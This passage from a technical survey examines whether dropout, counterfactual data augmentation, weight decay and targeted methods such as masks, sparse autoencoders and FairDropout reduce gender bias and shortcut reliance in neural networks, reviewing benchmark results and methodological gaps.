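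In ALBERT, dropout reduced the same two gender correlations and lowered accuracy by only about a point. But the model's own word choices became more gendered on both versions of DisCo, with the names measure rising from 3.1 to 3.9. Webster and colleagues still recommended keeping dropout, because it might also reduce correlations that nobody has thought to test for.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

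CDA weakens the correlation in the training data, which dropout leaves unchanged. In both models it reduced the similarity correlation far more than dropout did, with little or no loss of accuracy. Its weakness is that someone has to list the words to swap. The list covered gendered nouns but not first names, and BERT's score on the names measure barely fell.

To test whether CDA can help with words outside its list, Webster and colleagues trained a version of BERT for 100,000 more steps on text in which they swapped only names beginning with A to M. When they chose the gender of each replacement at random, the names measure fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for names beginning with A to M, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, which they had not swapped. Training only on sentences altered by CDA sometimes produced the opposite association between gender and profession.

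CDA adds text as well as balancing it, so some of its effect could come from the extra training examples. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* by training small BERT-like models from scratch. They trained one on text enlarged by about 59% with swapped sentences, and a control on text enlarged by the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. CDA clearly limited the growth of gender bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly.

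Later work has tried to make the altered sentences fit their context better. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced BERT's bias more than ordinary CDA did on a sentence-similarity task, but made no difference on biographies.

### What fine-tuning brings back

After pretraining, a language model is usually fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task, and the task data can contain the same correlations. Webster and colleagues tracked gendered correlations in BERT during fine-tuning on sentence similarity. The correlations grew in both the original model and the one pretrained with extra dropout, but they stayed lower in the dropout model. The extra dropout therefore had a lasting effect, but it did not stop the model from learning the correlations again.

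They also tried freezing some of BERT's 24 layers, so that fine-tuning changed only the rest. With most layers frozen, the dropout model lost accuracy, which suggests that dropout had removed some useful features. The CDA model remained as accurate as the original. Freezing 16 layers was a reasonable compromise for the dropout model, since it lowered the correlation and kept accuracy high.

The loss of useful features may also explain why coreference accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.88. For that task, the researchers froze all of BERT and trained only a small network on its features.

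### Missing controls

Webster and colleagues compared the dropout model with the public version of BERT, which lacked the additional 100,000 training steps on Wikipedia, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. Their search included the default dropout rate of 10%, which would have isolated the effect of dropout, but their table gives only the best setting. They chose that setting because it had the lowest correlations, so the reported figures probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat. The comparison with CDA isn't like for like either, because they trained the CDA models from scratch.

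Another problem is that a correlation coefficient can fall because a model's scores have become noisier. Suppose noise unrelated to gender adds $\nu$ times the original variance to the scores. The correlation then becomes

$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}.$$

With $\nu=0.7$, noise alone would lower the similarity correlation from 0.56 to 0.43. This explanation is plausible because dropout also made accuracy on that task unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across five fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.01 for the original model. For coreference, noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because lowering the correlation from 0.37 to 0.10 would take about 13 times the original variance.

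Differences between ordinary models can be as large as the effect of dropout. The public ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large models both had a coreference accuracy of 0.92, but their coreference correlations were 0.28 and 0.50.

### Retests on other models

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested dropout and CDA on smaller versions of BERT and ALBERT, and also on RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used the dropout rates that Webster and colleagues had selected for BERT and ALBERT, but trained the models for only 2,000 further steps on Wikipedia.

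They used three bias tests. SEAT measures associations in a model's internal features, such as whether sentences with female words are closer to sentences about family than to sentences about work. An effect size of 0 means no such association. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often the model favours a stereotypical sentence over an anti-stereotypical one, and 50% means no overall preference. The table's last column gives the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Each cell gives the result for gender before and after training with more dropout.

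| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 → 0.765 | 60.3% → 60.3% | 57.3% → 55.3% | 77.7 → 76.3 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.697 | 59.9% → 57.4% | 48.1% → 51.5% | 79.1 → 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 → 1.074 | 66.3% → 66.2% | 60.2% → 59.4% | 81.3 → 79.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.476 | 62.7% → 63.1% | 56.9% → 57.6% | 73.0 → 73.2 |

Bias scores on SEAT became worse for all four models. The StereoSet bias score improved noticeably only for ALBERT, which also became much worse at language. Training with dropout reduced how often it ranked a meaningful completion above an unrelated one from 89.8% to 77.5%. As Meade and colleagues point out, a model that chose at random would get a perfect StereoSet bias score of 50%, so the score can improve simply because the model has become worse at language. BERT's improvement on CrowS-Pairs amounts to five sentence pairs.

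The GPT-2 results show why the missing control matters. With dropout, the effect size rose from about 0 to about 0.87 on two of the six gender tests in SEAT. But the CDA version's effect sizes differed from the dropout version's by less than 0.04 on every test. The most likely cause of the rise is the extra training on Wikipedia, which both versions had.

It is also unclear how much dropout contributed to some of the improvements, because there was no comparison model with the extra training alone. On the SEAT tests for race, GPT-2's average effect size fell from 0.448 to 0.162 with dropout and to 0.139 with CDA. For religion, it fell from 0.376 to 0.134 with dropout and to 0.138 with CDA.

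Meade and colleagues found that the benefit does not carry over reliably to other measures of gender bias, at least with much less training. They did not repeat the coreference and sentence-similarity measures, so their results do not contradict the 2020 finding on those tasks.

Later experiments also gave mixed results:

- *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) found that dropout substantially increased bias in a GPT-2 model that its authors had pretrained on books. CDA had mixed effects.
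- Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, used the higher BERT rates on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Their bias score measures how differently a model rates two sentences that mention different social groups. Dropout reduced it by 9.6% in English and by 2.7% to 5.1% in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian, although they trained only on English text. CDA reduced it by 12.7% in English. They compared both with the original model, so the extra training may again have contributed.
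- Trhlik and colleagues raised dropout in BERT and two smaller models in 2026. It reduced bias less than the other methods they applied during further training, which included CDA.

In Zhou and Lu's experiments, SentenceDebias reduced the score by 22% to 38% across the five languages. This method estimates the direction associated with a bias in a model's internal features and removes that direction. Unlike dropout, it requires someone to specify which bias to remove.

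### Very high dropout in fine-tuning

In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) had more consistent success with images. They applied 90% dropout only to the last layer before the output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in that layer, so about 205 were active at a time.

The researchers took the networks, which had already learned general features from ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on four image collections: VLCS, PACS, Office Home and Terra Incognita. Each collection has four parts that share classes but differ in conditions. In PACS, for example, one part contains photographs of dogs and elephants and another contains sketches of them. The researchers trained on three parts and tested on the fourth, using each part in turn as the test set. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by accuracy on held-out images from the training parts.

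They compared dropout with two methods that combine versions of the network saved during a single training run. An ensemble averages these versions' predictions, and weight averaging averages their weights. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on the unseen parts.

| Data | No dropout | 50% dropout | 90% dropout | 95% dropout | Ensemble | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
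| Office Home | 71.4% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| PACS | 87.3% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Average | 72.0% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

On average, 90% dropout added two points over ordinary fine-tuning and about one point over an ensemble or weight averaging. A dropout rate of 50% gave about two thirds of that gain, so the result does not depend on finding a precise rate. The gain was smaller with a large vision transformer, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but ensembles and weight averaging barely helped that model.

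Zhang and Bottou attribute the gain to richer features. Ordinary training tends to keep a feature only if it lowers the loss when all the network's other features are present, so it tends to leave out redundant features that might be useful when conditions change. With 90% dropout, a redundant feature can lower the loss because the features that make it redundant are usually absent.

A dropout rate this high can also hide a shortcut that is spread over several units. If ten units carry the shortcut, 90% dropout hides all of them in 35% of presentations, whereas 50% dropout almost never does. But if a hundred units carry it, even 90% dropout hides all of them only about once in 38,000 presentations.

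### Why the method needs pretraining

The benefit disappeared when Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 from scratch on VLCS. The best dropout rate was close to zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

They attribute this to the difference between learning features and using them. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes a pretrained network only a little, so it behaves much like fitting a linear model to features the network already has. Dropout can then spread weight over more of those features. A network that starts from random weights must first learn its features, and very high dropout seems to prevent it from doing so.

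Results from two versions of ResNet-50 support this explanation. Dropout of 90% added 2.0 points to the version whose pretraining used many kinds of altered images, a technique meant to produce a wider range of features, but only 0.6 points to the version with simpler pretraining. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, the more varied pretraining raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 72.0%.

Pretraining could also affect whether dropout reduces a network's reliance on shortcuts. Izmailov and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet already had good features for recognising the birds in Waterbirds, so dropout during fine-tuning might lead the network to use them more. However, dropout does not distinguish bird features from background features.

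### Missing features and misleading ones

None of the four image collections isolates a known shortcut. The background, the texture and the animal's appearance all differ between photographs and sketches. Higher accuracy on sketches could mean that the network relied less on a spurious feature, or just that it had learned more ways to recognise a dog. Zhang and Bottou did not measure how predictions changed when only one feature changed.

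In the motivating example, each of several features predicts the label perfectly in training, but some are absent at test time. A model that depends on a single feature fails if that feature is absent, while a model that uses all of them still works.

In a minority group, the spurious feature is present but indicates the wrong class. Suppose a waterbird's shape, water and reeds each add 1 to a model's output for "waterbird". If fog hides the water, the output falls from 3 to 2 and the prediction is still correct. But if the bird stands in a forest, the ground and the trees each subtract 1, so the output is $1-1-1=-1$ and the model predicts "landbird". A model that used only the bird's shape would classify the bird correctly in both cases.

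Using more features therefore protects a model against losing one of them, but it can make the model more vulnerable when several spurious features point to the wrong answer at once. The results on new conditions are good evidence that high dropout can help with a change of domain, but only weak evidence that it reduces reliance on a shortcut.

### Little direct evidence from the shortcut benchmarks

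Few experiments appear to vary only ordinary dropout on Waterbirds, CelebA or Colored MNIST and report worst-group accuracy. One reason may be that ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds and CelebA, has no dropout in its standard form.

The experiments that include dropout don't establish whether it removes spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT models relied on negation words in MultiNLI despite the default dropout, but the researchers did not report a comparison without it. Shah and colleagues varied dropout, but only on synthetic data and at low rates.

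In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested a variant of dropout that reserves some units for particular training examples and switches those units off at test time, so that whatever they have memorised no longer affects predictions. This improved worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 77.8% on Waterbirds, from 69.1% to 75.6% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 70.3% on MultiNLI. Ordinary dropout does not reserve units for particular examples, and Nanfack and Belilovsky did not include it in their comparison.

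### Dropout in current language models

Dropout has become less common in language models, as *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes. The original transformer of 2017 used a rate of 30%, and BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released between 2018 and 2020, used 10%. The developers of LLaMA, released in 2023, did not report using any. Many developers of the strongest models in 2026 do not publish whether they use dropout, so the exact number who still do is not publicly known.

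The use of dropout has declined mainly because large models usually see each piece of text only once in pretraining, which leaves little overfitting for it to prevent. To test whether it still helps, Liu and colleagues pretrained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without it, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT model answered questions more accurately after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

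These results conflict with the 2020 advice from Webster and colleagues to keep dropout, but the two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues did not test for gender bias or any other shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and found marginally higher accuracy when it had been pretrained without dropout, but they reported only overall accuracy, not accuracy on the groups of examples where negation is misleading.

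A network can learn a shortcut without overfitting, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model. When Trhlik and colleagues trained their small model on unaltered text, it picked up social biases early, while its language ability improved more gradually. So if a model doesn't overfit, leaving out dropout is reasonable for accuracy, but we still don't know whether dropout would have changed the model's reliance on spurious features.

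Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT, and one editing method succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout led the model to store each fact in several independent places, so an edit could miss some of the copies. A second editing method showed no significant difference.

Dropout remains more common in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In fine-tuning, a model often sees the same examples several times. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with dropout, at a rate of 15% on MultiNLI, even for the models they had pretrained without it.

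## What has to be added for a network to stop relying on a shortcut?

Weight decay and dropout apply the same rule to every feature, so whether they help depends on how the core and spurious features appear in the data. They do better when someone supplies information that the training labels lack, such as which features cause the label, where the spurious feature is, which training examples contradict it, or which validation examples to use when choosing the settings.

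### Which features are causal

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties on a linear model with three kinds of input: known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcut features. Known concepts are features that an expert has identified as causes of the label. Unknown concepts are also causes, but nobody has identified them, so they are mixed with the shortcut features. The L1 and L2 penalties applied only to this mixture, so the model could use the known concepts without penalty. Even these ordinary penalties were therefore applied using some causal information.

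The experiments also included EYE, which combines L1 and L2 terms, and causal effect regularisation. The latter is an L2 penalty that divides each squared weight by the feature's estimated causal effect, which is how much the label would change if someone changed the feature. A feature with almost no estimated effect gets a very large penalty.

In the synthetic data, the label was

$$Y = 4C_1 - \tfrac12 C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2,$$

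with known concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ and unknown concepts $U_1$ and $U_2$, all independent. The shortcut $S$ took a different form in each of three settings, and in the test data it was random.

- **$S = 1.5C_1 - 0.5C_2$.** All the penalties worked. Any weight on $S$ could move to the known concepts, which cost nothing to use.
- **$S = -\tfrac12 C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$.** L1, L2 and EYE all made the model rely more on the shortcut.
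- **$S = Y$ plus noise.** L1, L2 and EYE again failed to reduce reliance.

Only causal effect regularisation worked in all three settings.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong in the second setting. There, $Y = 4C_1 + S$, so the model can fit the training data perfectly with any mixture in which $S$ carries a share $a$ of the last three terms and the real causes carry the rest. Hong and colleagues rescaled every input to variance 1, which makes the weight on $S$ equal to $2.29a$. For weak penalties, the choice of $a$ then depends only on the penalty:

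$$\text{L1: } 3(1-a)+2.29a, \qquad \text{L2: } 5(1-a)^2+5.25a^2.$$

The L1 penalty is smallest at $a=1$, where all the weight has moved from the two unknown concepts to the shortcut, because the shortcut replaces two features with one. The L2 penalty is smallest at $a=0.49$, where the weight is split almost evenly between the concepts and the shortcut. Causal effect regularisation multiplies the shortcut's term by 1,000, which reduces $a$ to about 0.001.

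Hong and colleagues set that factor of 1,000 by hand. To test the penalty separately from the estimation, they gave the shortcut a causal effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty works when the shortcut is already known. It doesn't test the harder step of estimating the effects from biased data.

Hong and colleagues also claim to prove that an L2 penalty never increases the size of the weight on a shortcut. This can't be true in general, because weight decay raised the spurious weight from 0 to 0.225 in the earlier example with an exact core feature. They show that the penalty shrinks the weights along certain combinations of features, but then treat the result as if it applied to each feature separately. Their experiments also contradict the claim. The table gives the mean squared error on test data as they strengthened the training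 correlation between one shortcut and one unknown concept.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The L2 penalty was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. EYE was worse still, with an error of 5.89 in the last row. L1 did much better than expected given its failure in the second setting, but its advantage disappeared abruptly between 0.33 and 0.41.

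### From linear models to networks and real data

The penalties were much less effective when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a multi-layer network. The network still used the shortcut even in the first synthetic setting, where every penalty had worked for the linear model. The researchers suggest that depth weakens the penalties, and they recommend simpler models. One likely reason is that the penalties did not apply to later layers, so the network could keep a small first-layer weight on the shortcut and amplify its signal in those layers.

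For the real datasets, they went back to a linear model on top of features from trained networks. In their Colored MNIST, colour matched the label in every training image and was reversed in the test images. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the AUC by nearly 0.9. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the model must have gone from ranking almost every pair wrongly to ranking almost every pair correctly, so it then relied very little on the shortcut.

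But the known concepts in this experiment came from a network that Hong and colleagues had trained on digits with random colours. The linear model therefore already had access to features learned without the shortcut, and the penalty only had to make it prefer them. Someone with only the biased images could not have obtained those features this way.

The other results were less favourable. On a two-class version of MultiNLI in which negation always meant contradiction in training, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made predictions worse. The third task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, from 19 medical variables and ten artificial shortcuts derived from the answer. The penalties worked poorly there, which Hong and colleagues attribute to how closely the shortcuts tracked the length of stay. They also had no expert list of causes for this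 task, so they counted a variable as a known concept if its correlation with length of stay was above 0.1, a test that a spurious feature could easily pass.

### Where the cue is in the input

If one input is known to mislead a network, developers can hide it during training and leave the others unchanged. For example, imitation learning can train a driving network to copy a human. If the network's inputs include its own past motion, it can predict braking from the fact that the car is already slowing down, and may then never start to brake by itself. Hiding the past motion in some training examples would force the network to rely on its view of the road.

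The table compares ordinary dropout with dropout on the spurious input only, using the linear model from the earlier example with a noisy core feature. The comparison shows how much it matters which inputs are dropped.

| Training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, same source | Error, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 |
| Drop both inputs half the time | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.861 |
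| Drop only the spurious input half the time | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.297 | 0.609 |
| Always remove the spurious input | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Targeted dropout more than doubles the core weight, which ordinary dropout leaves unchanged, and gives a lower error in both columns, but a spurious weight of 0.25 remains. Removing the input eliminates the shortcut but triples the error on data from the same source, where the input was informative. Removing past motion from a driving network's inputs has the same drawback, because past motion also indicates the car's speed, which the network needs to judge when to brake.

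In photographs, the cue is in a different place each time, so somebody has to mark it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, studied training with masks that mark the irrelevant pixels of an image. An established method, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty on how strongly the output $f$ responds to those pixels:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\sum_j m_j\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

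where $m_j$ is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 for a relevant one. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

The derivative measures only the effect of very small changes to a pixel, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still change its prediction when a whole patch changes colour. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest derivative anywhere within a range of changes to the masked pixels. They can't compute this maximum exactly for a network, so one version of their method samples random changes, another searches for changes that make the derivative large, and a "certified" version calculates an upper bound.

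They tested the methods on handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade reveals the digit in training but not in testing, on the ISIC skin photographs, and on images of plants where the background is the shortcut. Each cell gives average accuracy over the groups, then worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Standard | Older penalty | Certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patches | 63.9%, 22.4% | 92.2%, 85.4% | 97.0%, 94.7% |
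| ISIC | 82.0%, 51.7% | 72.5%, 63.0% | 85.4%, 71.5% |
| Plants | 70.8%, 52.5% | 74.5%, 64.8% | 82.7%, 82.3% |

On the digits and the plants, the certified version nearly closed the gap between the worst group and the average. On ISIC, it left a gap of 14 points, and the version that samples random changes did better, with 78.2% in the worst group.

An imprecise penalty can lower overall accuracy. On ISIC, the older penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10, and Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to relevant and irrelevant regions alike. When they deliberately damaged the masks, shrinking them had little effect, but enlarging them did the most harm because a mask that is too big also covers part of the core feature.

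### How much of this was weight decay?

The comparison with standard training is flawed because standard training used no weight decay, while the older mask-based methods did. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of images with masks and kept weight decay fixed, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay hardly changed. On the digits, their accuracy depended strongly on the strength of weight decay and fell quickly on either side of the best value. Ghitu and colleagues concluded that weight decay may be the main control on shortcut reliance in many earlier methods, or is at least indispensable to them.

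This is one of the better results for ordinary weight decay, possibly because relying on the patch takes larger weights than recognising the digit. The patches for the ten digits differ only in shade, and neighbouring shades are so close that a network needs large weights to tell them apart. The digit itself covers many pixels, so a network can recognise it with smaller weights. If this explanation is right, weight decay favours the intended rule here, unlike in most of the earlier examples.

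The certified version behaved differently on the digits. It used no weight decay, and adding some made little difference. It failed only when there were no masks at all, so its success clearly depended on the information about the cue. But on a set of skin images with coloured patches, the method's accuracy dropped rapidly when the researchers changed the size of the network.

Masks also work only when the cue occupies its own part of the image. They can mark a background or a patch, but not the colour of a digit or the gender of a face. If the masks cover only some of an image's shortcuts, the network may rely more on the others, as Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge.

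### Where the cue is inside the network

Another option is to find the cue among the network's internal features. Le and colleagues had little success with this on ISIC when they disconnected individual units, because many units responded to both the patch and the skin lesion. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) first separated these mixed signals with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's features through a wider layer, in which an L1 penalty keeps most units inactive. Each unit in that layer then tends to represent one recognisable thing.

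The researchers measured how strongly each of these units correlated with the presence of the cue in a few labelled images. They switched off the 1% with the highest correlations, then passed the reconstructed features to the original output layer without retraining the classifier.

With 25 labelled images per group, this method raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 33.5% to 74.9%. Last-layer retraining with the same labels reduced it to 20.6% and needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. The method worked almost as well with labelled images of benign lesions only. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. But with AlexNet, an older image network, it rose only from 20.2% to 41.2%, while last-layer retraining reached 58.4%.

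On Waterbirds, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed roughly constant until Ahsan and colleagues had switched off more than 70% of the autoencoder's units. They take this as a sign that the method cleanly separates the shortcut from the core features, but it could also mean that the exact choice of units matters less than they suppose. They do not report switching off the same number of randomly chosen units, which would have distinguished these explanations.

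### Which examples are exceptions

A training set with exceptions to the shortcut already contains evidence against it, but without group labels nobody knows which examples are the exceptions. Signs of memorisation may help identify them. Nanfack and Belilovsky used CelebA photographs of 100 blond men, who are the exceptions in that dataset, and 100 people from the other groups. For each photograph, they removed units from a trained network until its prediction flipped. Predictions for the blond men generally flipped after fewer removals, which suggests that the network had stored them individually in a few units. For about three quarters of the blond men, removing those units improved worst-group accuracy on the test set.

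FairDropout reserves some of a layer's units for memorising particular training examples and switches those units off at test time. All the examples share the layer's other units. Nobody has to identify the exceptions to the shortcut, because every example gets the same number of randomly chosen memorising units, and the exceptions presumably use theirs the most.

In one CelebA run, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the memorising units on and about 80% with them off. In the full comparison, all settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy, without group labels. Last-layer retraining balanced the classes rather than the groups in this comparison, so it is weaker than in the earlier results. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

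| Data | Standard | FairDropout | Last-layer retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 82.1% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 68.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% | 70.3% |

FairDropout beat standard training on all five datasets, but it still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group on CelebA. Confining memorisation does not by itself remove a shortcut, because a rule that uses only the background requires no memorisation. The shared units must also learn the core feature, and the method does not guarantee that they will. The result also depends on how many units are shared. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 71.7% with a fifth of the units shared, but 56.1%, well below standard training, with half shared.

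In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) used regularisation to find examples where the shortcut fails. They compared a fully trained network with a regularised one on held-out data, collected the examples on which the two disagreed, and adjusted the fully trained network's last layer on those examples. The regularised network can be the same network with dropout switched on, but a copy from early in training generally worked best.

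Early stopping on its own did badly on the benchmarks because the network learned the shortcut first, but that order is useful here. If the early copy follows the shortcut and the later one has learned something of the core feature, the two should disagree mostly on exceptions to the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues gave the first evidence that these disagreements contain a higher share of worst-group examples. The table compares worst-group accuracies.

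| Training | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, balanced classes | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer, disagreements with early copy | To choose settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | To retrain and choose settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

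On every dataset, retraining on disagreements came within about three points of retraining with group labels. It needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, and sometimes for as few as 20 examples. Part of the benefit on Waterbirds comes from the held-out photographs, which show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that holding out part of the training set helps even without group labels. They trained a network on one part, then retrained its last layer on the other with balanced classes. Both parts contained the same correlation, yet this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over training on the whole set, for reasons they could not explain.

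### How the settings are chosen

Selecting a model by worst-group accuracy adds information without changing the training. Puli and colleagues tuned standard training with and without group labels, and comparing the results gives a rough estimate of the effect. Tuning with group labels raised worst-group test accuracy by 15.3 points on CelebA and 1.7 points on Waterbirds, but lowered it by 0.6 points on CivilComments. With only two runs per figure, the two small differences could be due to chance.

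The gain was large on CelebA because the training runs differed so much there. Selection can't improve on the best model that training produces, and on Waterbirds even the selected network misclassified 29% of the worst group.

Delzer and Bender had too few minority examples in their validation sets to select models reliably. In most of their experiments, each minority group had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model classifies 80% of a minority group correctly and another 60%. With two images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. With 133 images, as in the smallest groups of the Waterbirds validation set, the worse model would almost never score higher.

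### When exceptions and group labels are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under these conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the versions shown below, except for the follicles, the cue matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images in each minority group. They first trained ResNet-18 from scratch in the standard way, with regularisation that grew stronger during training, and kept the model with the best ordinary validation accuracy. They then tried to correct that model with each method.

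Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, they tested two methods that estimate the cue's direction in the network's internal features. One removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then identifies the edited images whose true class has not changed, and these are added to the training set with their original labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct group labels, which the fifth method does not need.

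| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Remove direction | Penalise direction | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
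| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse than on the standard benchmarks. To keep the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender gave it no extra data, so it had to reuse eight training images per group. The network had usually memorised these already, which left almost no loss to correct. The follicle data had 93 images per group, and the network had not memorised them all. On that data, last-layer retraining gave the best worst-group result. Group DRO again depended on strong regularisation. Of five weight decay strengths between 0.01 and 1.0, 0.1 generally worked best.

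Correct group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps of the regions that influenced each prediction. They got usable labels for only five of nine dataset versions, and had to pick out most of the clusters by eye. On one version of the tissue data, group DRO's accuracy in the worst group was 75.6% with correct labels but 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

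Some of these differences are noise. For the squares, penalising the cue's direction gave 75.2% with the inferred labels and 53.6% with the correct ones, even though the inferred labels were almost perfect. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to having only two validation images per minority group.

Training on edited images gave the best average accuracy over the groups in six of the nine dataset versions. It needs no group labels, but a teacher has to judge four edited images for every original, or about 4,000 for most of these datasets. In the experiments, Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Even with this teacher, the method left about half of the worst group misclassified in the smiling task. On the version of the tissue data where group DRO did well, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from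 42.1% to 36.2%.
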